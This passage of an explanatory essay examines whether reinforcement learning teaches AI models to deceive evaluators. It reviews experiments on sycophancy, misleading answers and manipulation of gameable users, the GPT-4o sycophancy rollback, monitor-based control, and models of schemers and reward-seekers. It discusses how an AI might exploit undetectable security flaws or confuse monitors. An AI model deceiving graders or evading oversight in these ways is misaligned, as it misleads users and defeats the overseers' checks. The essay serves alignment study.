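| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators worked as hard as before, using the full three minutes on the questions and spending slightly longer on programs written after training than on earlier ones. In a control where the researchers rewarded actual correctness, the models got more answers right and misled people far less often when wrong, so the problem was the original reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

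This is strong evidence about incentives, at least for evaluators working under time pressure, but weak evidence about motives. After training, the faulty programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, and they were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on those tests. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict and exploit human tests. A simpler explanation is that a policy rewarded for passing easy tests got good at passing them, including the ones people write. Wen and colleagues call the effect "unintended sophistry", where "unintended" refers to the developers' intentions, not the model's.

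A misleading answer is also not a lie if the model is confused. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined this using an AI shopping assistant. The customer wanted a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, but could see only the prices. The assistant was told that the cheapest product had the feature, that it lacked it, or nothing either way. The researchers compared Llama-3-8b before and after training for immediate customer satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about the feature, it claimed that the product had it 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. When it had been told that the feature was missing, the rate of false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

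The researchers estimated the model's beliefs separately, from the probabilities it assigned to the answers to multiple-choice questions. By this measure, training changed the model's claims much more than its beliefs. This supports the part of Cotra's premise that requires the model to know better than its evaluator. It doesn't show much cunning, though, because the trained model also claimed the feature in 97.8% of the cases where the product really had it, so it was saying yes most of the time whatever it believed. Even this crude policy is well rewarded when customers can't check any of the claims before giving their rating.

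*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can learn to deceive only the people who reward it for doing so. The researchers repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. A minority of these users were "gameable", meaning that they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while giving appropriate advice to everyone else.

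This is the third row of the table of lies, in which the model misbehaves only where misbehavior is rewarded. The model distinguished users by clues in their background descriptions. Some descriptions included the word "gullible", but the effect persisted when the researchers removed that hint. However, all the users were simulated, and the researchers had specified which ones would reward bad advice. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually has no information about the individual annotator who will grade it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

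The researchers looked for motives by letting one of these models write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often it was willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. In rare cases it gave an openly harmful reason. If the reasoning is sincere, the model had persuaded itself that it was helping, which differs from seeking a thumbs-up. But the reasoning may not be sincere, so the researchers draw no firm conclusion about intent.

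### Remedies that change the game

Cotra considers several remedies that developers were already using in 2022 or could easily have adopted. She expects them to improve Alex's everyday behavior, but objects that each would still leave some way to gain reward by deception.

Hiring better evaluators might not remove the incentive to deceive. If the Church had appointed its most brilliant scholars as graders, they would still have marked Alex down for its astronomy. The *Appendices* describe a scheme in which Alex talks to third graders while sixth graders grade its honesty, then talks to sixth graders while ninth graders grade it, and so on. Alex might learn from this that someone better informed is always watching. But Alex would also know that Magma must eventually run out of wiser people. It could behave as though the best evaluators Magma can plausibly hire were grading every episode, and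 deceive only where it could fool them.

Evaluators can also improve by waiting to see what happens. *RLHS* (2025), an earlier paper from the group behind the shopping study, tests "hindsight simulation", in which evaluators see a simulated account of what followed from the AI's advice before they rate it. A customer, for example, would learn that the television wasn't 8K. In simulations and experiments with people, this method served users' real interests better than immediate feedback did, and users stayed highly satisfied. It is probably the most promising remedy for lies that come to light quickly. Its developers concede that a simple simulation may miss the consequences of complex processes with many stages, which include the supply chains and financial crises that Cotra discusses.

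Another remedy is to change the instructions. A developer could tell Alex to act as a very wise and ethical person would after long reflection. If Alex knows who is grading, she argues, it will act the way ordinary people imagine such a person would act. (A later technique called inoculation prompting changes the training instructions for a different purpose, to limit what a model learns from cheating that it gets away with.)

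Developers could also require Alex to justify its actions. Cotra thinks this would work well in mathematics and physics, where a proof or a demonstration can easily settle a question. In policy or economics, people have to weigh less conclusive arguments, and the most persuasive argument isn't reliably the most correct. Evaluators can even be wrong about what counts as good evidence, as the Church would have been if it had asked Alex to support its astronomical claims with scripture. Two proposed fixes are to have AIs debate each other and to break a hard claim into pieces so simple that nobody could misjudge them. Cotra knew of only one systematic experiment on debate, which used people instead of models and found that dishonest debaters often had a winning strategy.

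Wen and colleagues' question-answering model had to justify every answer. Before reinforcement learning, it sometimes started by arguing for one option and ended up defending the other, which exposed the error. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent, and it supported them with selective quotations or invented statistics that evaluators found convincing. One evaluator cited such statistics as the reason for agreeing.

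Varied training data might help by making evaluators' errors cancel out. Cotra gives the example of an agent trained to collect a gem in a maze. If the gem is always yellow, the agent may learn to go after anything yellow, but training it with gems of many colors makes it more likely to learn to look for gems. Similarly, Alex might learn to ignore the biases of any one group if it received feedback from many groups. Cotra accepts that uncertainty about who was grading it would make Alex somewhat less manipulative. But flattery works on almost everyone, and Alex could pick up clues about its likely graders. She also thinks variety could backfire. In a narrow set of tasks, a simple rule such as "be honest" might always score best, whereas constant novelty would give Alex practice at working out what scores well in each situation.

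Developers can also add many training situations in which good behavior scores best. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into each round of training, making up as much as 75% of the data. The therapy chatbot remained nearly as harmful, but it did better on published tests for sycophancy and toxicity. It had learned from the added data to behave well in situations that resembled the tests, but the gameable users still rewarded it for behaving badly.

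In adversarial training, Magma could give Alex an apparent chance to hack the website where evaluators enter their scores, then punish it for trying. This would make Alex wary of such chances, so it would pass up some real ones. But if its research led it to a security flaw that depends on facts about hardware that no human knows, Alex could exploit the flaw with confidence, because nobody at Magma could have planted it as a trap. Alex will find more such opportunities as it does more original science.

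Correcting rewards afterwards has a similar problem. If Magma discovers a deception and changes the reward from positive to negative, Alex could learn to maximize the final recorded reward by avoiding only the deceptions that people might later uncover.

Shapira and colleagues derive a newer remedy from their theorem. They subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a user's false belief, and they prove which penalty keeps training from increasing this agreement while changing the model least in other ways. In the example where agreement always earns one extra point, the right penalty is one point, and the model still agrees with the mistake 30% of the time, as it did before training. To apply the penalty, developers need to know which beliefs are false. If they are mistaken, as the Church was, they will penalize agreement with true beliefs. They also need an automatic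 detector of agreement, and the researchers warn that a model might learn to exploit the detector's errors.

Cotra's replies give good reasons to think that some incentive to deceive survives each remedy, but they don't estimate how large it would be. In the 100-question example, the checks cut the reward for selective lying by about two thirds, and real remedies might cut it by much more. A small remaining advantage matters only if training reliably responds to it, and it leads to disaster only if the rewarded actions are dangerous.

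### Auditing what people can recognize

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objects on that last point. He thinks very basic countermeasures might defeat this particular threat, as long as people would recognize the dangerous actions as bad if they saw them. His main proposal is to label a collection of bad actions and train another copy of the model to watch for them. If models learn to do whatever scored well in training, as the argument fears, then this copy will have learned to flag bad actions, and there is no particular reason for it to fail. The watched model might try to confuse the monitor with misleading input, but Greenblatt still expects that people would probably have to make egregious mistakes in oversight for this threat to kill them. He does take the danger of misalignment in general seriously, and attributes about half of the existential risk from it to scheming.

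Greenblatt and Cotra could both be right about present-day systems. A monitor may overlook a flattering remark or a subtle bug and still catch an attempt to take over the server that stores the rewards. Greenblatt and Cotra disagree about what happens when AI systems do research that people can't follow. Greenblatt's condition fails if a person could look at the dangerous step and see nothing wrong, and Cotra expects such cases to become common after deployment.

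Williams and colleagues tried a rough version of such monitoring by having GPT-4o-mini filter out harmful conversations before each round of training. In one of their settings, a booking assistant's tool always fails, and the customer can't see the failure. Without the filter, the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The filter stopped this lie, but the assistant learned to talk customers out of the trip instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. This is harder for a monitor to recognize as misconduct. In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the blatant cases, but the model became harmful anyway by learning from the borderline conversations that remained.

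The experiment only partly tests Greenblatt's proposal. GPT-4o-mini followed written instructions and was not trained on labeled examples of bad actions. It was also used only to filter the training data, whereas a monitor could keep checking the model's actions after release. In the therapy setting, GPT-4o-mini could still recognize the finished model's bad advice, so a monitor would have had a good chance of catching it. A monitor would have been more likely to miss the booking assistant's evasions.

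General-purpose tests are a poor substitute for this kind of monitoring. When only 2% of therapy users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on published tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activations. In earlier research, a similar probe identified bad programs from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing on programs from a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training.

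On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users found that it flattered them, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It did not publish an experiment separating the effects of the changes, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

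User ratings may be especially prone to this problem. With a thumbs-up button, the person who wrote the prompt also grades the response. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a reward will favor agreement more strongly in this situation, because people who hold a mistaken belief tend to prefer answers that agree with it. They have not tested the conjecture.

The update also passed OpenAI's pre-release checks. Its automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. The small group of users in a trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. OpenAI thus used user approval both as a reward in training and as a reason to release the model.

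People recognized the sycophancy quickly once the model was in general use. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. This fits Greenblatt's view that people can correct behavior they can recognize, although here they recognized it only after release. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let such problems block a launch, even when user trials looked good.

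## Second premise: varied tasks favor one general strategy

Cotra expects varied training to teach a model a single general strategy of working out what will score well and doing it. A less serious possibility is that graders' mistakes only teach the model separate bad habits, such as flattering users in one setting and writing special cases for faulty tests in another.

### Why breadth matters

Cotra points out that a network that had to predict only the New York Times's wedding announcements could do well by memorizing them. A network that only had to be passable at predicting many kinds of text could rely on crude statistics about words. Neither shortcut works for a network that has to be very accurate on many kinds of text. She thinks this is why language models learn deeper regularities, such as how cause and effect works, and she expects practice on many hard tasks to put the same pressure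 on Alex.

That argument is about skills. The argument about motives depends on how training updates add up across environments, where an environment is a type of task together with its grader. Training strengthens a pattern of computation in the network in every environment where it helps produce high-scoring actions. A pattern that helps in all environments therefore gains more than a habit that helps in only one, provided that strengthening the general pattern in one environment also makes it more active in the others.

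General patterns of behavior also do better on unfamiliar tasks, which is why Cotra worries that training on varied tasks could backfire. A habit of patching failed unit tests doesn't help a model with its first request for business advice, but being able to work out what its grader wants gives it a starting point.

### The behavioral selection model

In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, researchers at Redwood Research, turned this kind of reasoning into a general method for predicting an AI's motives, called the behavioral selection model. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, meaning any computation in the network that influences the AI's actions. Some patterns are motives, because they favor whatever actions the AI believes will bring about a certain result. The result can be large, such as long-term power, or small, such as a closing bracket after every opening one.

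To predict which patterns will last, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal chain. A coding agent's actions, for example, affect the number of tests passed and a reward model's score, which add up to its reward. The reward determines how much influence the pattern behind those actions will have on the deployed AI, and that influence in turn affects the world.

The next step is to place a candidate motive on the chain and ask how an AI with that motive would behave in training, and whether that behavior would strengthen the motive. An AI that wants only the correct tests to pass loses points wherever a test is wrong, while an AI that wants reward does not, so training strengthens the desire for reward more.

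Three families of motive do as well as possible by this standard. Fitness-seekers want influence over the deployed AI's behavior for its own sake, or want a close cause of that influence, such as reward. Schemers want something that influence leads to, such as long-term power, and so need to score well to get it. The third family consists of mixtures of narrower motives, which Mallen and Shlegeris call "optimal kludges". One such mixture might combine a drive to pass tests, including faulty ones, with a drive to write code in the style that the reward model scores highly. With the right weights, this mixture earns as much reward as the other two families.

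All three families behave identically in training, so the model narrows the list of likely motives but can't determine which one the network learns. That depends on what the network tends to learn for reasons other than score. Simplicity favors one general motive over a long list of special ones, since the network may need fewer parameters to store it. Speed favors the list, because the network can act on a habit without reasoning about graders. Speed also counts against schemers, which have to reason from a distant goal back to the need for reward. But a great many distant goals would lead to scheming, which makes it more likely. Pretraining favors the behavior the network had before reinforcement learning, and Mallen and Shlegeris think this still explains much of what current models do.

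Developers also select among models, because they test a finished model and may retrain it instead of releasing it. A model that takes any available reward, however harmful the action, could fail such a test, so testing selects against pure reward-seekers. It favors models with the intended motives, or schemers competent enough to pass.

Mallen and Shlegeris therefore treat fitness as strong evidence about a motive and combine it with these other inclinations, much as a Bayesian combines evidence with a prior. Redwood Research calls it "far from certain" that fitness-seekers will arise at all, and doesn't consider reward-seekers an especially likely kind.

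### A toy model of how reward-seeking spreads

*Physics of RL*, an essay from 2026, puts the breadth argument into equations. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into two kinds: those in which the model reasons about how to get reward and acts accordingly, and all others. In environment $i$ the expected reward is

$$R_i=p_i\,s_i+(1-p_i)\,\ell_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that an attempt is reward-seeking, $s_i$ is the average score of reward-seeking attempts, and $\ell_i$ is the average score of the others, called the local skill. Each of these is a sigmoid of an underlying parameter, so $p_i=\sigma(z_i)$, $s_i=\sigma(x_i)$ and $\ell_i=\sigma(y_i)$. If training follows the gradient of reward, the parameters change at these rates:

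$$\dot z_i=\alpha_z\sum_j C^{z}_{ij}\,p_j(1-p_j)(s_j-\ell_j)$$

$$\dot x_i=\alpha_x\sum_j C^{x}_{ij}\,p_j\,s_j(1-s_j)$$

$$\dot y_i=\alpha_y\sum_j C^{y}_{ij}\,(1-p_j)\,\ell_j(1-\ell_j)$$

The constants $\alpha$, called "learnabilities", set how fast each parameter responds to training. The constants $C_{ij}$ measure how much an update in environment $j$ transfers to environment $i$. In the first equation, reward-seeking becomes more common when it outscores the local skill. In the other two, each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it.

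The model makes several strong assumptions: all the environments train in parallel, their effects add together, and both kinds of attempt could eventually earn the maximum reward. It also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward does not improve reward-seeking attempts at the same task, which the essay concedes is probably unrealistic.

In a single environment, reward-seeking competes with the local skill, meaning the ability to do that environment's task directly. Reward-seeking starts out rare, so the model gets nearly all its practice at the local skill. Reward-seeking wins if it starts with a higher score and the local skill improves slowly, or if it starts with an equal score but improves fast enough to pull ahead soon. Otherwise the local skill catches up, and thinking about reward gives the model no further advantage.

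Suppose there are $N$ identical environments with equal transfer $c$ between every pair. The equations are the same as for one environment, except that each of the three learnabilities is multiplied by $1+(N-1)c$, with its own value of $c$. If reward-seeking transfers perfectly and local skills don't transfer at all, adding environments makes reward-seeking spread faster without speeding up the local skills.

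While $p$ is small and transfer is perfect, the first equation gives $\dot p\approx\alpha_z N p^2(s-\ell)$, so $1/p$ falls at the rate $\alpha_z N(s-\ell)$. Let $A$ be the integral of $\alpha_z(s-\ell)$ over the time the local skill takes to catch up, and let $p_0$ be the starting value of $p$. Reward-seeking becomes common if $NA$ is greater than about $1/p_0$. With $A=20$, this takes about 50 environments if the model starts out reward-seeking in one of every 1,000 attempts, and about 100 if it starts at one in 2,000.

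The essay's simulations fit this pattern. The number of environments needed for reward-seeking to win forms a roughly straight line against its starting frequency on a log-log plot. The result is similar when the environments differ and skills transfer only between similar ones, as long as reward-seeking scores higher on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills.

These conditions matter more than the exact curves, and the equations don't determine them. The essay warns against taking the details seriously and proposes training small language models to reason about reward at a chosen starting frequency, running reinforcement learning on one environment and then on several, and checking whether more variety lets reward-seeking prevail from a lower starting frequency.

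One reader of the essay also suggested that the equations should account for the effort of reward-seeking, since thinking about the grader may not be worth it if the AI could simply get better at the task. Another noticed that arithmetic also transfers widely, and arithmetic isn't reward-seeking. This is a serious gap because the equations compare reward-seeking only with skills that transfer poorly, so they don't show whether it would beat an equally general motive.

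### Fifty environments and two general strategies

Suppose a company trains a model in 50 environments. In 48 of them, the grader gives a score of 1 for doing what the user asked. In the other two, the grader wrongly gives 0 for doing what was asked and 1 for something else. The strategy "do what was asked" therefore averages 0.96, while "work out what the grader will reward" averages 1.00. Both strategies are active in all 50 environments. A narrow habit, by comparison, might earn 1.00 in one environment and never be active in the others.

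Early in training, most attempts are poor and the average score is 0.50. The table shows how far each pattern exceeds that average, summed across all the environments where it is active.

| Pattern | Active in | Average score there | Total above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow habit | 1 environment | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| Do what was asked | 50 environments | 0.96 | 23 |
| Work out what the grader wants | 50 environments | 1.00 | 25 |

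Breadth gives both general strategies a large lead over the habit. It doesn't favor approval over obedience, because the ratio of their totals, 25 to 23, is the same as the ratio of their scores in an average environment, 0.50 to 0.46. Two mistaken graders account for that entire 0.04 gap. If the company corrected them, both strategies would total 25, and breadth would give no reason to expect one over the other.

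A small gap in score can still determine which strategy training favors. The average score rises as poor attempts disappear, and it is 0.98 once only the two strategies remain, in equal shares. "Do what was asked" then scores below average, so training begins to weaken it.

If the company added 50 more environments with accurate graders, the average gap would fall to 0.02. The total advantage of approval-seeking would still be two points, all of it from the same two environments.

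The example also favors the approval-seeker by assuming that it always predicts its grader correctly. If it guessed wrong and scored 0 in three of the 50 environments, it would average 0.94, and obedience would score higher. How well a model predicts its graders therefore matters as much as how often they are wrong. Cotra's assumption of high situational awareness is important here because a less perceptive model could lose more by guessing wrong than it gained from graders' mistakes.

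### Mixtures of motives

A model could also match the pure approval-seeker's 1.00 on these 50 environments by doing what was asked in 48 of them and learning one special habit for each mistaken grader. Mallen and Shlegeris describe this kind of mixture.

A 51st environment with a new kind of mistake could break the tie. The mixture has no habit for it and scores 0 at first, while the approval-seeker scores 1 immediately if it can tell what the grader will reward. Mallen and Shlegeris think training would then shift influence toward the more general motive, and would do so again each time another new kind of mistake appeared.

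But they also find it highly plausible that the surprises run out. If a developer uses only a few types of reward function, such as one fixed reward model and many sets of test cases, one narrow motive for each type could earn all or nearly all of the available reward. For example, if unit tests grade all of a hundred thousand programming problems, a habit of satisfying unit tests works for every problem. So the breadth argument depends on how varied the grading mistakes are, and the number of tasks can badly overstate that variety. Training separate specialists and merging them afterwards, as several developers have done, probably weakens the argument further, because each specialist is trained with fewer kinds of grader.

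Christiano, who defends most of Cotra's argument, grants much of this. He thinks that optimizing reward doesn't do much better than various "soups of heuristics", so we can't strongly predict which of them training will produce. In his view this is a good objection to someone who is certain that an AI will seize power to get reward, but a poor one to someone who puts the chance at 50%. He adds that the soups don't lead to takeover in the same way, so the question matters for more than the model's psychology.

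### Variety and the yellow gem

Varied training might instead rule out approval-seeking. The maze agent learned to chase yellow objects instead of gems, but training it with gems of many colors would have made it more likely to learn the intended goal.

Variety does rule out many wrong goals. A habit of writing long answers, for example, would lose points whenever graders preferred short ones. The gem example works because the designers could reward the agent for collecting a blue gem and withhold reward for touching a yellow star. But they can't build a training episode that withholds reward from an agent for successfully getting it. Højmark and colleagues similarly argue that training doesn't penalize a reward-seeking policy that correctly anticipates its grader, because that policy scores well.

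Varied training would eliminate habits that work with only some graders and leave the strategies that work with all of them. Doing what was asked can be one of those strategies if the grading is accurate enough. But varied training can't replace accurate grading, and if the graders' mistakes also vary, it may favor a model that seeks approval.

### Whether training finds the better-paid strategy

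The argument so far is about which strategy would earn the most reward, but a training run might not find that strategy. Cotra thinks it would be dangerous to count on that. The developer would be betting that deep learning is powerful enough to produce a model that transforms science, yet weak enough that the model still behaves well when another strategy would predictably earn more reward. She accepts that gradient descent (adjusting the weights in small steps) may be suboptimal in many strange ways, but doubts that those ways will be the most convenient ones for people.

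Christiano made a similar point to Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, who had called it a "non-trivial and quite specific hypothesis" that a model which gets reward by performing tasks would go on to get it by taking over the training setup. Christiano replied that a policy that cares about evaluations scores better than one that cares only about the task, so the question is whether training finds the better-scoring policy. Someone who says it won't is predicting a specific failure, and Christiano thinks the burden of proof is on them. He called his own hypothesis very natural and gave it about even odds.

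Ngo and Christiano were partly arguing about different things. Ngo later explained that he doubted models would want reward for its own sake in a way that extends to long-term power-seeking, but he expected models with other long-term goals to pursue reward as a means. Christiano's answer is about which policy training finds, and it doesn't establish that the policy wants reward as an end.

In the *Appendices*, Cotra describes evidence that would change her mind:

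1. Researchers show that a pretrained model has some ability, such as recognizing the color red.
2. They design a reward that should favor using it, for instance by rewarding the model whenever it approaches a red object.
3. They predict that the model will do some other particular thing instead, such as approaching purple objects because gradient descent finds that goal more natural.
4. The prediction comes true.

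She would want many such successes in different domains. She thinks anyone who expects a powerful model not to play the training game is in effect claiming to know a specific way that gradient descent consistently falls short, so she wants to see people predict such shortfalls correctly. She admits that most people, including optimists, would expect these results to be very hard to produce.

She also found experiments on 2022 models fairly unpersuasive, because those models lacked the situational awareness to play the training game. In a deliberately extreme analogy, she compares such experiments to aliens experimenting on mice to learn whether the humans on an approaching spaceship will conquer them. The analogy is weaker now because some models reason about their graders without being prompted to.

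### Starting points and early lessons

One way in which training can fall short is easy to predict: it can't strengthen a strategy that the model never tries. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (2026), from a group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning shapes the result, makes this precise for a single task. The policy chooses between options, and the parameter $\theta_i$ that controls option $i$ changes at the rate

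$$\dot\theta_i=p_i\,(r_i-\bar r),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of choosing the option, $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar r$ is the current average reward. A common option with a small advantage can therefore gain faster than a rare option with a large one.

Geodesic considers a model that can honestly solve 80% of its tasks but can also cheat, which always works. Honest attempts therefore earn an average reward of 0.8, while cheating earns 1. If the model starts out doing both equally often, it learns to cheat. If cheating is rare enough at the start, the model learns honest work first and switches to cheating only after much more training. In simulations that estimate the gradient from a handful of attempts, as real training does, chance in the first few steps can lead identical starting models to different outcomes.

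If the two general strategies above score 1.00 and 0.96, the equation shows that the lower-scoring one can stay more common for a long time if it starts that way. If the model initially tries to work out what the grader wants in 10% of attempts, that strategy takes about 170 units of training to reach 50%, where one unit is a step at a learning rate of 1. It takes about 1,350 units from 1% and about 12,700 from 0.1%. Halving the gap between the scores doubles all three figures.

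Mallen and Shlegeris think something like this already happens. Many current models probably finish training without cheating in ways that would have been rewarded, because they never tried to. Cotra asked about this kind of predictable shortfall, but the protection it gives weakens if the model often reasons about graders from the start, or if developers train for much longer. In the smooth version of Geodesic's model, training always ends up favoring the highest-reward option.

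Cotra had considered an argument of this type, which compares Alex to a child. Adults catch small children who steal, and most of those children grow into adults who don't steal even when they could get away with it. Alex might likewise learn early, while it is still clumsy, that clever tricks are bad. She thinks early training could just as easily instill some other attitude that happens to go with high scores, such as curiosity, and she doubts that an aversion to tricks would survive consistent and significant rewards for deception. Alex also wouldn't start reinforcement learning with a child's lack of knowledge. It would already have read many papers about reward and might adopt the strategy of maximizing it almost at once.

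Geodesic's equations support her first reason only if the reward for deception is large or training is long. With a gap of 0.04, an early aversion that keeps approval-seeking rare could last through a whole training run. Her second reason depends on what the model retains from pretraining. Knowing what reward is makes the strategy of maximizing it easier to find by chance, but doesn't by itself make a model try to maximize it.

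Another argument is based on inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Perhaps honesty is simpler than deception, since a liar has to keep track of both the truth and the story. Cotra concedes that this could matter if honesty earned nearly as much reward as deception, but she expects a significant difference. She adds that people manage to lie when enough depends on it, as undercover agents do. Her reply also depends on the size of the difference in reward, which she doesn't estimate.

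Some researchers are reassured that gradient descent tends to work better than theory predicts. For example, very large networks often generalize well even though they have enough parameters to memorize their training data. Cotra replies that "better" in these cases means better at whatever the training measured, which is not reassuring when the worry is about high-scoring behavior itself.

If the two strategies earn the same reward, inductive bias and the starting point determine which one the model learns. Geodesic proves that when two options share the highest reward, the one that starts out more common keeps increasing its lead. The same holds for two motives that produce identical behavior in training, and the developer sees no difference between a run that favors one motive and a run that favors the other until the model meets a situation where the motives lead to different behavior.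 Cotra leans toward expecting the training game to win even in a tie, but doesn't defend that view in her essay. On Geodesic's account, developers could influence the outcome of a tie by changing which motive is more common before reinforcement learning starts.

Højmark and colleagues found that the tendency to side with the grader rose over a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They expect it to rise further with more training, because tracking the grader earns high scores in many environments. But they compared earlier and later stages of one run, so the rise could come from the amount of training rather than its variety. Separating the two would take runs of equal length on narrow and broad sets of tasks.

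## First reply: reward is not the optimization target

Alex Turner objects that training can favor approval-seeking without producing a model whose goal is approval. He published *Reward is not the optimization target* in July 2022, the same month as Cotra's essay. It challenges the assumption that an agent trained with reward will try to get reward, which Turner himself had held through his doctorate in reinforcement learning theory. A standard textbook encourages this assumption by describing reinforcement learning as learning how to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal".

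Turner expected generally intelligent agents to have some weaker values related to reward, but he thought reward would not be their main motive. If they had to choose between doing the task and getting reward, he thought they would not reliably choose reward.

### What one update does

The essay's first premise is that reward enters the training algorithm as a multiplier, and the algorithm never hands it to the policy as a goal. Suppose a robot sees trash on the floor and can either put it in the can or leave it. The network produces a number for each action, called a logit, and converts the two logits into probabilities:

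$$\pi(\text{can})=\frac{e^{z_{\text{can}}}}{e^{z_{\text{can}}}+e^{z_{\text{leave}}}}$$

Both logits start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.50. The robot puts the trash in the can, and its trainer presses a button that delivers a reward of 1. Suppose the logits are themselves the parameters that training adjusts, and the learning rate is 0.1. The policy gradient then changes them by

$$\Delta z_{\text{can}}=0.1\times1\times(1-0.5)=+0.05,\qquad \Delta z_{\text{leave}}=0.1\times1\times(0-0.5)=-0.05.$$

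The probability of using the can rises to $1/(1+e^{-0.1})$, or about 0.525. A reward of 10 would have moved the logits ten times as far and raised the probability to about 0.73. A reward of 0 would have changed nothing. The reward sets the size of the step, but the robot doesn't receive it as an input, and the calculation contains no instruction to pursue it.

The next premise is that the update strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. A real network calculates its logits from internal features. Suppose there are two features, one that equals 1 when the network detects trash and one that equals 1 when it anticipates reward, and each logit is a weighted sum of them. Training changes each weight by the amount calculated above times the value of its feature. If the robot detected the trash and wasn't anticipating reward, the weight from "trash" to "can" rises by 0.05, while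 the weight from "reward" to "can" doesn't change because its feature was 0.

This leads to Turner's third premise, that training cannot strengthen reward-directed thoughts in an agent that has none. He imagines that the robot later learns what the button does and considers pressing it. Pressing it would trigger an update that makes the robot more likely to press it again. Turner sees no reason the robot would want that, since its past updates strengthened noticing trash and putting it away, not choosing an action because it leads to an update. He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because people readily assume that an agent wants something called a reward.

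The essay describes a way for an agent to become a reward optimizer. If a person eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, the reward strengthens that thought along with the others, and after enough repetitions the person may come to act for the sake of reward. In the two-feature example, this is the case where both features equal 1 and both weights rise by 0.05. The argument therefore depends on whether such thoughts occur early in training. In 2022, Turner answered that nobody had given a reason to expect them. A robot working in a blue room could equally well think "putting the trash away will lead to the wall being blue", and nobody worries that robots will come to pursue blue walls.

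### Training can build new thoughts

The two-feature example treats the features as fixed, but training also changes what a network's features respond to. Paul Christiano raised this problem in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*. GPT-3 began as random numbers and ended up processing the meanings of words. Training could not have produced that change if it only strengthened features the network already had.

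Turner accepted part of this criticism. He originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but he changed the wording in November 2022 because this isn't true in general. In the revised essay, he wrote that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations and so "chisels cognitive grooves" into the network. He still maintained that changes are local, meaning that training most easily builds on what the network already computes. For example, an agent that already runs from wolves can easily learn to run from bears.

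He also gave a reason to expect training to build some new features and not others. Suppose training rewards an agent for moving right when a maze's exit is on the right, but not when a wall is there. The network has to distinguish exits from walls to score well, so training will build features that do this. It doesn't need a feature for the value in the computer register that triggers the update. Richard Ngo similarly argued that reward should be harder to learn as a goal than things the policy can observe, because policies receive rich streams of text and video but do not observe reward during an episode. He compared this to people, who come to care about children more easily than about genes.

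Christiano thought genes were a poor comparison, because people knew nothing about genes while they evolved, whereas a capable model will obviously understand reward during training. He suggested comparing the wish to have children with the wish to leave a legacy after death. Many people want a legacy even though they will never observe it.

The maze example supports Turner because a reward there always means an exit. In the leap-year example, where one test in ten is wrong, a network that computes only whether its function is correct loses a point. It does better with a feature for what the tests check, and better still if it adds one for the grader's taste in comments. Faulty grading therefore pushes training toward features that are closer to the grader's judgment. It still doesn't require a feature for the register, since predicting the tests and the grader's taste already earns full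 reward. On this version of Turner's premise, it is hard to see why a model would care about the number itself, but it could still care about passing tests or impressing graders.

### Exploration

Some theorems seem to guarantee that reinforcement learning ends in a policy that gets as much reward as possible, but they depend on covering every option, and real agents don't try everything. An AI that tried every available action at least once would soon destroy itself. Turner discusses value iteration, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated values for every state. If one distant state carries a huge reward, neighboring states gain value, then their neighbors, until the best policy from anywhere is to travel there. Turner points out that if this applied to people, learning would force everyone to cross the world for cocaine, which it doesn't.

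He illustrates this with an agent that has learned to collect raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, and then meets a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. Policy-gradient training updates the agent only on what it does. If the agent enters the maze once in a million episodes, about a million episodes will pass before an update favors the blueberry. An agent that understood this could stay out of the maze on purpose, because eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries and collect fewer raspberries.

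Turner is right that the theorems don't settle what happens in practice. But Christiano replied that incomplete exploration protects the intended goal only if reward and task completion never differ in ordinary training. Human judgments are always a little off, so the agent will encounter cases where they differ even without looking for them. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, defended a weaker version of Turner's claim. Reward and task completion may match closely enough in an agent's first examples that it comes to care about the task. If it then becomes intelligent enough to manage its own situation, it may avoid cases where the two differ, as people avoid addictive drugs.

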